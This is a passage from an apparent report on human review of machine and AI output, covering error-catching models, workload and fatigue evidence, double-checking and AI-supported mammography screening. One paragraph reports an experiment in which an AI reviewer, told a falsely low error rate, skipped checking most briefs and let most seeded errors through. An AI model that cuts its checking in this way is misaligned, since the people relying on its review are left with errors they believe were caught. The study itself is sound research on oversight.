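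An organisation can estimate k by giving reviewers cases with seeded errors and a time limit. If they catch a share s of the errors in V minutes, then k = −V / ln(1 − s). A reviewer who catches 33% in 2 minutes has a k of about 5 minutes, so she should catch about 55% in 4 minutes. If she still catches only 35%, she probably needs better information or training rather than more time.

### When the queue grows and the staff doesn't

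Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a week, 50 of them wrong, and its handlers spend 5 minutes on each. The number of claims then doubles. The table shows some of the insurer's options, again with k = 5:

| | Time per claim | Errors | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims | 5 minutes | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| 2,000 claims, same staff hours | 2.5 minutes | 100 | 39 | 61 |
| 2,000 claims, same staff hours, half left unchecked | 5 minutes or none | 100 | 32 | 68 |
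| 2,000 claims, twice the staff hours | 5 minutes | 100 | 63 | 37 |

If the queue doubles and staff hours stay the same, the number of escaped errors more than triples, because there are twice as many errors and the handlers catch a smaller share of them. If staff hours also double, the catch rate stays the same, but twice as many errors escape as before the queue grew. To get back to 18 escaped errors, the handlers would need about 8.5 minutes per claim, or 3.4 times the original staff hours.

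In the table, checking every claim briefly catches slightly more errors than checking half of them for longer. But the result reverses if a handler needs a minute to open and read each claim before looking for errors. She then catches about 26 errors by hurrying through all 2,000 claims and about 28 by checking a random half at the old pace. Most real tasks have some such overhead, so an organisation that is short of staff may do better to leave its lowest-risk cases unreviewed than to rush all of them.

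When automation takes over the easy cases, those left for human reviewers may need more time than the old average. In their review *Fatigue in radiology*, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) point out that if AI removes the straightforward normal scans, the remaining ones will be harder. An insurer that starts paying simple claims automatically should measure again how long its handlers take on the remaining claims.

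Making errors easier to find has the same effect on the catch rate as adding time. If the software marks the relevant figure on the invoice and this halves k, a handler catches as many errors in 2.5 minutes as she used to catch in 5.

### Reviewers who overestimate the machine

A reviewer who can choose her own pace has to decide when to stop looking. Lijo works out when she should. Suppose an escaped error costs 600 minutes to put right later, and an error she finds costs 10, so finding one saves 590 minutes. If the machine error rate is q, the chance that a claim still contains an undetected error after V minutes is qe^(−V/k). In the next minute, she finds such an error with probability of about 1/k. Another minute is worth spending as long as

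qe^(−V/k) × 590 / k > 1

With k = 5, she should stop when the chance of a remaining error falls to 5/590, or 0.85%. This takes 12.3 minutes if the machine is wrong on 10% of claims, 8.9 minutes if it is wrong on 5%, and less than a minute if it is wrong on 1%. In all three cases, 0.85% of claims have an escaped error. On this model, a more accurate machine saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce escaped errors until its own error rate is below 0.85%, when she shouldn't check at all.

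This all depends on the reviewer knowing the machine's error rate. If the software is wrong on 10% of claims and she believes it is wrong on 1%, she spends 0.8 minutes on each claim instead of 12.3, and errors remain in 8.5% of claims instead of 0.85%. She looks much faster to her manager, but Lijo calculates that her mistake loses 33.5 minutes per claim once the extra errors are counted. Overestimating the machine's error rate by the same factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes per claim, so it is safer to trust the machine too little than too much.

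These figures rest on strong assumptions. Each output contains at most one important error, every repair is correct, and the reviewer never changes a correct output. She also decides in advance how long to look, and weighs her own time against losses that may fall on someone else. Lijo shows that a reviewer who overestimates the machine still works at least as fast and lets through at least as many errors if detection follows a different curve, but the exact numbers of minutes depend on the exponential formula.

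Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers rather than people. One AI model checked short financial briefs that another had drafted. Each brief had nine figures, and Lijo had put a wrong figure into 30% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When they gave the rate as 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

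The AI reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only by not looking. People also miss errors after looking, as in the prescribing experiment. The AI's instructions stated what checking and escaped errors cost, which few human reviewers know. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much people would cut back on checking. Lijo works on an AI product, which the paper doesn't evaluate, and prepared the paper with substantial help from the family of AI models tested in it.

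The closest human evidence that Lijo discusses comes from an experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it averaged 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more errors per 100 answers, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had few consequences for them. Lijo accepts that the data can't separate these explanations.

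### Experiments that made people work faster

In 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and her colleagues tested whether speed itself causes errors by setting the pace at which five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist read 12 scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made major misses on 6 of 60 scans at normal speed (10%) and 16 of 60 at double speed (27%). Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

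The search formula predicts a similar increase. Halving the time turns a miss rate into its square root, so if every scan had one major finding, a miss rate of 10% would become 32%. If only half of the scans had one, the share of scans with a major miss would rise from 10% to 22%. The observed 27% falls between these predictions, but with so few scans this is weak support for the formula. The increase of 17 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points even if all the readings were independent. In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), an interview about the experiment, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study with a more typical mix of cases.

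Other small experiments have found no harm from speed, or even a benefit. Whitaker and Cox, in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, gave 21 student radiographers 30 X-rays of bones and joints. Seven students had 15 seconds per image, seven had 30 seconds and seven had no time limit.

| | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities found | 80% | 83% | 76% |
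| Normal images correctly passed | 86% | 74% | 73% |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 78% | 75% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and groups of seven could easily differ this much by chance. The fastest students did make the fewest false alarms, though, and Whitaker and Cox cite an earlier experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which fourteen radiologists also made fewer false alarms under time pressure. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time, but they said they couldn't have kept it up.

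If these results hold up, a time limit could reduce the wrongful change rate along with the catch rate. Because most of the output of a very accurate machine is correct, a reviewer checking it might then do less damage if she worked faster, and even less if the organisation sent her fewer cases.

According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, a review by Muroff and Berlin found that many studies of speed and accuracy used few radiologists and a limited number of images. The radiologists in these experiments also worked without a machine's answer to check.

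### Time pressure with an AI's answer on the screen

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. Twenty-eight pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first did this alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

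| | No time limit | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its estimate) | 0.49 | 0.55 |

People relied more on the AI when they had less time. This may be why the time limit seemed to hurt them less with the AI than without it, though that difference could be due to chance. Everybody used the AI in the second round, so practice may explain part of the improvement over the first.

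Extra reliance also makes the AI's mistakes more harmful. Some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells. The AI reduced the average error, but after seeing its estimate, participants moved from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 cases (7%), and from the wrong side to the correct side in 29.

There were 19 harmful switches with the time limit and 19 without it. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to be sure of the difference. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a later analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI's estimate had more influence under time pressure. Participants with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

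Rosbach and colleagues note that people relied more on automation under time pressure in some earlier experiments and less in others. How much people rely on it may depend on whether doing the task takes longer than reading the advice. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that hospital pathologists have a pile of specimens to get through rather than a countdown, so they can spend extra time on one case if they hurry through another.

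### Workload and errors in ordinary practice

Studies of real work usually find more errors on busier days. The findings are correlations, and busy days differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as who is working and which patients come in. But these studies cover far more cases than the experiments do.

Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, looked at 5,191 CT scans of the bowel that seven radiologists had read at two hospitals. The radiologists found a polyp or cancer, confirmed by later tests, in 12.3% of patients when the scan was their first of this kind that day, but in 7.6% when it was their fifth or later. The odds of finding one fell by 7% with each successive scan.

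Obaro and colleagues think it unlikely that the result arose because patients with polyps were nearer the front of the queue. Doctors may mark some scans as urgent, but both hospitals normally read scans in date order. The radiologists also don't seem to have simply become reluctant to report doubtful polyps. If they had, later tests should have confirmed a larger share of the polyps they did report, but the share stayed at about 90%.

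At one hospital, the radiologists sped up over the day, from about 20 minutes per scan to 16. Radiologists at the other hospital didn't speed up, but detection declined similarly there, so hurrying can't fully explain the decline. Radiologists who usually read more slowly also found more polyps, but this is weak evidence because the comparison included only seven people.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, found a similar pattern in brain and spine scans at a large US hospital. Radiology Business reports that error rates were lowest when radiologists read 19 to 26 scans in a shift, and 226% higher when they read 67 to 90. At those rates, a shift with 75 scans would contain about 12 times as many errors as one with 20. Radiologists at the hospital routinely re-read scans that a computer had picked at random, and colleagues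 confirmed any errors they found, so the figures don't depend on complaints from patients or doctors.

An organisation comparing busy and quiet shifts should compare errors per case, as the 2024 study did, because a longer list gives more chances to make a mistake even if each scan is just as likely to go wrong. Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts* reports that, in another study by Ivanovic's group, radiologists read an average of 46.6 scans on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. A gap like this can appear even if workload has no effect on accuracy. Suppose half of all shifts have 20 scans, half have 50, and every scan has a 1% chance of an error. Shifts with an error then average 41 scans and error-free shifts average 33.

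Time per case is even harder to interpret in ordinary records. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* describes a study that compared 564 scans with errors to a control group without them. Radiologists had spent longer on the scans they got wrong. Difficult scans take longer and are also easier to get wrong, so this result doesn't show that working faster would have prevented errors. For the same reason, an insurer that plots errors against reviewing time may find that its slowest reviews have the most errors. To learn how more time would affect errors, it has to vary the time reviewers are given or compare cases of similar difficulty.

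*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* compared errors where the radiologist failed to see something with errors where the radiologist saw it but misjudged it. Failures to see happened later in the shift and when radiologists were reading faster, at 6.0 scans an hour compared with 5.0 for misjudgments. This fits the search model, in which hurried reviewers miss errors because they never see them.

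Checking prescriptions before a hospital dispenses them is much closer to a review step. Gorbach and colleagues (2015) found that pharmacists' error rate rose with the number of orders they verified in a shift, though this is also a correlation.

### Reviews that take about a second

Sometimes the time per case is so short that an organisation can judge a review step without estimating k. In 2023, ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported that the insurer Cigna used software to flag claims where the procedure didn't match the diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it, and that company doctors signed off on the denials. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

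At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours. Even if doctors could find a wrongful denial in an average of 10 seconds, they would catch only 11% of them by spending 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them.

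The 1.2 seconds suggest that the doctors' approval gave very little protection against the software's errors. They don't show how many of the denials were wrong, and there may have been few errors to catch if the software's rule was accurate.

The usual quality figures may also stay the same when the volume of work is high. In a study of 802 software developers whose output doubled (He and colleagues, July 2026), the merge rate (the share of their changes that went into the shared code) and the revert rate (the share that somebody later undid) both stayed flat. Review may have been as good as before, but neither rate can establish that.

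A reversal happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than write a fix. Some faults take months to appear, and others never lead to a reversal. People handling twice as much new code may also have less time to look for faults in old code.

The doubled queue from earlier in this section shows how this could happen. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 changes, miss 18 of the 50 bad ones, and developers later revert 5 of those. The revert rate is 0.5%. Output then doubles to 2,000 changes, reviewers have half as long for each, and they miss 61 of 100 bad ones. If developers revert 10 of those, the revert rate is still 0.5%, although the catch rate has fallen from 63% to 39%.

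The merge rate would barely change either, rising from 96.8% to 98.0% if reviewers rejected only the bad changes they caught. To find out whether review has gotten worse, a company needs to check a random sample of merged changes or seed some errors for reviewers to catch.

### Long sessions

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. For two hours, people watched a clock hand that moved in equal steps and reported when it occasionally made a bigger jump. The share of jumps they noticed fell by 10% to 15% in the first half hour and fell more slowly after that. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In most later experiments, false alarms fell along with detections, so people had mainly become more reluctant to report a signal rather than less able to see one.

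Breast screening seems prone to lapses in attention, because readers go through batch after batch of mammograms and very few show cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in 46 English screening centres. Two readers examine every woman's mammograms, usually in the same order, so if attention fades, both are least attentive for the last women in the batch. In a randomly chosen half of the batches, one reader worked in reverse order, so that at least one reader should have been reasonably fresh for each woman.

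| | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 597,505 | 596,642 |
| Cancers found | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Cases where the readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

Changing the order made no detectable difference. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 percentage points). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so it rules out a gain that large.

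The trial tests the remedy more directly than it tests whether attention fades. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and a second reader who deferred to it would have gained little from being fresh. But the researchers also looked at how individual first readers performed during a batch. As the readers went on, they recalled fewer women but found the same share of cancers. They seem to have improved slightly, mainly by raising fewer false alarms. According to Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study*, this held for up to 60 cases, and the researchers suggest that batches of up to 60 are likely to be beneficial.

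Differences in the task and the readers may explain why this result differs from Mackworth's. His participants missed a jump if their attention lapsed briefly, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. The screening readers worked on real patients, had to read at least 5,000 cases a year and had their performance audited regularly. Their batches were fairly short, with a median of 35 women. At a cancer rate of 0.88%, most batches contained no cancer, so readers could not have learned to expect one at a particular point.

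Tests of radiologists after a full day's work show some decline in accuracy. In an experiment described by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for broken bones before and after a day in the clinic. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a similar test with chest scans, trainees got worse but not experienced radiologists. The largest drop, from 0.926 to 0.806, was among 12 radiologists and trainees who read X-rays after a night shift.

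Hospital records also show effects of long hours, but these are often smaller in absolute terms. Among ten trainees who worked more than ten hours in a row, major errors rose from about 1% of images to 2% in the last two hours of the shift. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites figures for X-rays, ultrasound and CT showing major disagreements with a later reading in 0.13% of daytime cases and 0.14% of overnight ones. The gap was wider for more complex scans, with disagreements in 0.15% of cases by day and 0.23% overnight.

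Laboratory tests may exaggerate the effect because they use far more abnormal images than radiologists see in a clinic, and radiologists behave differently with such sets. Hospital records may understate it, since colleagues don't notice every mistake and tired staff may leave difficult cases for the morning. The screening trial avoids most of these problems, but it covers only the decline within one batch, so it can't rule out a decline over a ten-hour shift.

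The trial also can't show what would happen without a second reader. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary by the British research funder, applies the findings only to programmes in which two people read each case. A claims handler resembles the screening readers in that she works at her own pace and the claim stays in front of her. But she may review claims alone for eight hours, with little feedback on how she is doing. An insurer should therefore measure its own handlers rather than assume that they tire like radar operators or stay as sharp as mammogram readers. (Reviewers may also lose skill over months of relying on the machine, which is a separate problem from tiredness.)

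### Breaks, rotation and interruptions

Obaro and colleagues suggest that radiologists read no more than four bowel scans without a break and spend at least 20 minutes on each. A four-hour session could then consist of two blocks of four scans with half an hour between them. This seems sensible, but the study didn't test it because nobody assigned the radiologists to take breaks or work without them. Radiologists could also easily meet a minimum time by leaving the scan open while doing something else.

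Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found that researchers had not yet robustly tested break schedules, interruptions, caffeine or lighting in real radiology departments. They think the end of a long shift may offer more room for improvement than the end of a single batch. A department could, for instance, schedule safety-critical work early in the shift or change shift lengths.

The same reasoning supports rotating people between tasks. A handler could review claims for an hour and then phone customers for an hour. The change would probably relieve the monotony, but she would need time to get back into reviewing, and none of these studies measured whether reviewers who rotate catch more errors.

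The evidence on interruptions is also thin. Interruptions made no measurable difference in the prescribing experiment with medical students, where half-finished orders stayed on the screen. A review screen should therefore save the reviewer's place and show which fields she has already checked. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton warn that AI that highlights suspicious areas may itself interrupt reading sessions with false alarms and lead radiologists to recall more healthy patients.

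An organisation whose reviewers work on a computer could test breaks itself, much as the screening trial tested reading order. The software could randomly assign each session to have a break or not, and place seeded errors throughout. If reviewers catch 60% of seeded errors with a break and 50% without one, the organisation would need about 390 seeded errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if a few reviewers see most of the errors. Recording the position of each seeded error in the session would also show when the catch rate starts to fall, which is the best guide to how long a session should be.

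## Adding a second check

When too many errors escape even though the reviewer has enough time, organisations often add a second reviewer. If two claims handlers each miss 40% of the software's errors, and miss them independently, 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% get past both. The real share is usually higher, because the second handler is more likely to miss an error if the first one missed it.

### How dependence changes the result

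Engineers who assess nuclear power plants allow for this with a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It comes from Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft that became final in 1983. Let N be the second checker's miss rate when working alone. Of the errors the first checker missed, the second then misses this share:

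- low dependence: (1 + 19N) / 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6N) / 7
- high dependence: (1 + N) / 2

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all three formulas have the form a + (1 − a)N. The weight a is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. It is as if the second checker accepted a share a of the first checker's misses without looking and checked the rest independently. Multiplying the result by the first checker's miss rate gives the share of errors that both miss.

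| Dependence | Escape both checks if each person misses 40% | Escape both checks if each person misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0.25% |
| Low | 17% | 0.5% |
| Moderate | 19% | 0.9% |
| High | 28% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 40% | 5% |

Dependence between two checkers increases missed errors proportionally more when the checkers are good. If each misses 40% of errors, high dependence lets through less than twice as many as independence does, but if each misses 5%, it lets through about ten times as many. Multiplying two small miss rates to show that a process is safe could therefore badly underestimate the errors that get through.

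The weights are guesses. Yang and Park write that the weights never had a documented basis and that the handbook recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park's first estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, range from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed both steps of a pair. The same student did both steps, so the results are weak evidence about two people checking each other.

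Swain and Guttmann describe an older experiment with electronics inspectors that is closer to a review step. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the second and third each found about another 15%. The first two inspections together therefore found about 60%, whereas independent inspectors with the same catch rate would have found about 70%. By the formula above, the weight between these two inspections was about 39%, between moderate and high. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing.

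### The handbook's estimates for a single checker

Swain and Guttmann also estimate how often a checker misses another person's error:

| Kind of check | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written material | 20% |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check that involves taking a measurement | 1% |
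| Routine check by a second checker, after the first | 50% |

They allow no credit at all for a third routine checker.

These numbers rest largely on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors, who found 30% to 90% of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production. They also assumed that the checker does the check and can see the error without having to interpret anything. The 10% is a poor guide for an insurer's claims handlers, since people missed at least half of the machine's errors in most of the experiments described earlier.

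### Why two people miss the same errors

The most avoidable reason a second check misses errors is that the second person knows what the first one decided. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt, then watch the meter while the assembler tightened it. Instead, he asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. The check was calculated to catch 90% of wrong settings but caught none, so the true failure rate was ten times the calculated one.

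Two reviewers who see the same machine advice can also make the same mistake without conferring. In the earlier experiment, when the AI was wrong about a meal, people working without AI picked the wrong ingredient 51% of the time, and people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately did so 92% of the time. If people's errors were otherwise independent, two people would both be wrong on about 26% of those meals without AI, and on about 85% if both had seen the suggestion immediately. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second doesn't help much if both can see the machine's answer.

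Some errors are also hard for everyone to catch. Suppose each handler misses 10% of easy errors and 70% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so each handler misses 40% overall. Two handlers working independently would both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones. That is 25% overall, compared with 16% if every error had the same 40% chance of being missed. Fosshage tested people who watched someone else do a simple assembly task and found that their chance of detecting an error differed between types of error. Giving the observer a job aid had only a limited effect.

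Finally, each person may expect the other to catch the error. Watson and Sides (2018) describe this in *Check Mate*, based on their consulting work for a British nuclear operator. They also found that two-person checks had become habitual and that people were reluctant to challenge someone who outranked them.

Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that knowing about a later check can make people so careless that the check does more harm than good, and they knew of no case where this had happened. Their view is plausible if the second checker catches 90% of errors, since the first person would have to make ten times as many to cancel the benefit. It is less safe for a weak, dependent check. If two handlers each miss 40% of errors when working alone, and their dependence is high, the second misses 70% of what gets past the first. The second check then achieves nothing if the first handler's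 miss rate rises from 40% to 57%.

### Nurses who check each other's drugs

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose on her own. In a primed check, the first nurse tells her what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and asking her to confirm that it contains 5 ml.

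Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses at work and found that they double-checked more than 90% of the doses for which it was compulsory, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), found that primed checks, in which the first nurse gives the second information that could influence the result, did not significantly reduce errors. A hospital that counted signatures would have concluded that the policy was working. Westbrook's study included too few independent checks to show whether they would have worked better.

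The wider evidence is also limited. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks.

Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague as reasons nurses take shortcuts. Some nurses also consider the check pointless. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse giving an unchanged dose for the third shift explained that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is fair for the prescription, which somebody has already checked several times, but the nurse giving today's dose can still draw up the wrong amount.

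Staff may also not know what a double-check involves, or may skip most of it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid, the median participant performed one of the double-check's seven items. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% of participants did.

A hospital could require fewer checks and make sure that nurses do them properly. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, found that double-checking only high-alert drugs during preparation detected errors more effectively than double-checking all drugs. This is only weak support, because the units that checked selectively may have differed in other ways. But the result is plausible, because nurses who have to double-check every drug, even vitamins, will probably start confirming without looking.

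### Fingerprint examiners who don't know the first answer

In blind verification, a second fingerprint examiner compares the prints without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. The 2011 fingerprint study gives some idea of how well this can work, because many examiners judged the same pairs independently. No two of them made the same false match, so a second examiner would have caught all six. But with so few false matches, two examiners would hardly ever have made the same one by chance anyway.

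Wrong exclusions are more informative because there were many more of them. At the rates given earlier for one examiner (7.5%) and for two (0.85%), a second examiner would repeat about 11% of the first one's wrong exclusions, compared with 7.5% if their errors were independent. The weight in the THERP formula is then about 4%, which is close to low dependence. This dependence presumably reflects pairs that were hard for everybody.

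This result is much better than the inspectors' or the nurses', but the study can't show how much of it is due to blinding, because no examiner saw anyone else's answer. A second check also catches errors only in the decisions a laboratory verifies, so a laboratory that sends only declared matches to a second examiner will miss wrong exclusions, which were far more common in the study.

### What happens when the reviewers disagree

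The escape rate tells only half of the story, since a second reviewer can also spoil correct outputs. How often this happens depends on what the organisation does when the two disagree. Take the claims handler from the beginning, who catches 60% of 50 errors and wrongly changes 4% of 950 correct claims, and add a colleague who performs the same and whose errors are independent:

| Rule | Errors that escape | Correct claims spoiled | Total errors | Harm if an escaped error counts ten times |
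|---|---|---|---|---|
| One handler | 20 | 38 | 58 | 238 |
| Change the claim if either objects | 8 | 74 | 82 | 154 |
| Change it only if both object | 32 | 2 | 34 | 322 |
| A third handler settles disagreements | 18 | 4 | 22 | 180 |

Letting either handler change a claim catches the most errors but nearly doubles the number of spoiled claims. This rule is the best if escaped errors are ten times as harmful as spoiled claims, and the worst if the two are equally harmful. Requiring both handlers to object catches fewer errors but also spoils fewer claims.

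Asking a third handler to settle disagreements does well on either measure. It also adds little work, because the third handler would read only the claims on which the first two disagree, about 97 of the 1,000.

Dependence also reduces these gains. If it is high for both kinds of error, and the third handler judges the disputed claims at her usual rates, the last rule produces about 40 errors instead of 22. This is still fewer than the 58 from one handler, but it takes more than twice the work.

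### Letting AI decide who gets a second reading

Having two radiologists read each screening mammogram takes a lot of their time, and radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's full results.

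The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the screening.

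| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the 73.8% and 98.5% come from epocrates, a medical reference service. The figure of about 80% follows from these rates and the trial's earlier finding that screening with AI found 29% more cancers. Radiologists also did 44% less screen reading, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Double reading takes two readings per woman, so a 44% cut leaves about 1.12 per woman, which means that only about one woman in eight could have had a second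 reading.

The trial is strong evidence that the AI arrangement was not much worse than double reading, but weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

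On the same figures, screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms within two years, or ever. But ecancer also reports that women in the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers afterwards, which suggests that finding some of the extra cancers early mattered.

The radiologists could see the AI's marks, so their checks were not independent of the AI's. The marks could have misled them, as wrong AI scores badly misled radiologists in an earlier experiment. The trial can't show whether the benefit came from the marks or from using second readings where cancer was most likely, because the AI group had both. A programme that adopted only the scores to save radiologists' time might not get the same result.

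### A second person, a second machine or more time

By the search formula from the last section, a handler who catches 63% of errors in 5 minutes catches 86% in 10. Two handlers who each spend 5 minutes and work independently also catch 86%, because each misses 37% and 0.37 × 0.37 is about 14%. If errors escape only because nobody looked long enough, adding a second handler catches no more of them than doubling the first one's time. It catches fewer if the two handlers tend to miss the same errors, or if the second needs a few minutes to open and understand the claim.

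A second reviewer catches more of the errors the first one missed when the two know different things. Suppose a handler can't recognise 30% of the errors however long she looks, and catches 44% in 5 minutes and 61% in 10. If she and a colleague with the same gap in knowledge each check for 5 minutes, they also catch 61%. If the colleague's gap is unrelated to hers, they catch about 69%. The insurer should therefore pair a handler with someone who has worked in a garage, for example, rather than someone who took the same training course. The Swedish doctors who asked a cardiologist about a doubtful heart tracing did something similar, and only for the cases that needed it.

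A second program is attractive when there are too many cases for people to read. The insurer could have it read every invoice and send a handler only the claims where the two disagree. If each program is wrong on 5% of claims and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 95 of 1,000 claims and are both wrong on only two or three. If their errors are highly dependent, they disagree on about 48 and are both wrong on 26. When they make the same mistake on those 26 claims, nobody sees them. The handler also has fewer claims to read, which makes the second program look better than one whose errors are independent.

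A second program may well make many of the same errors as the first. On 191 of 1,200 parliamentary questions, the eight language model configurations all gave the same answer and differed from the human coders. If their errors had been independent, all eight would have been wrong together on fewer than one question in 10,000. A second program probably needs a different source of information to be of much use. For example, it could add up the charges for individual repairs on the invoice instead of reading the total again.

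Before it commits to any of these, the insurer can measure dependence by having two handlers review the same 100 seeded errors without seeing each other's answers. If each handler misses 40 errors and both miss 28 of the same ones, the second missed 70% of what the first missed, and the weight a is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 50%. Because this estimate rests on only 40 first-handler misses, the true weight could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%, but that is enough to rule out independence. The insurer could also give some handlers twice as long on similar errors, run the second program on the same errors, and compare how many additional errors each option catches per extra hour of work.

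## Judging whether the review step is good enough and monitoring it

Instead of having one or two people check a machine's output, an organisation could take the simpler course of using the output without review or having people do the work without the machine. To be worth keeping, the review step should normally perform better than the machine alone and no worse than people without the machine.

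Schlicker and colleagues propose both comparisons, but suggest that oversight may count as successful if people using the AI either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than people alone. That standard is too easy to meet. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, participants easily beat an AI that was always wrong, although they would have done better without it. In the first block they did worse than the AI, but apparently no worse than people working alone. Oversight therefore met one of the two criteria in every block.

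A stricter standard, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls synergy, would require people and AI together to outperform both people alone and AI alone. Many organisations don't need this, since a review step that performs as well as unaided people in half the time may well be worth having.

### Running the tests

In the original example, the software alone gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and the handler's review raises this to 58. Suppose handlers who read the invoices without the software would get 80 wrong. The software with review then makes fewer errors than people alone but more than the software alone, so the insurer should keep the software and change the review. But if an escaped error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled claim, the review cuts the harm from 500 units to 238 and passes the comparison with the software. The insurer should choose these weights before it sees any results,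 so that it can't pick ones that make the review look good.

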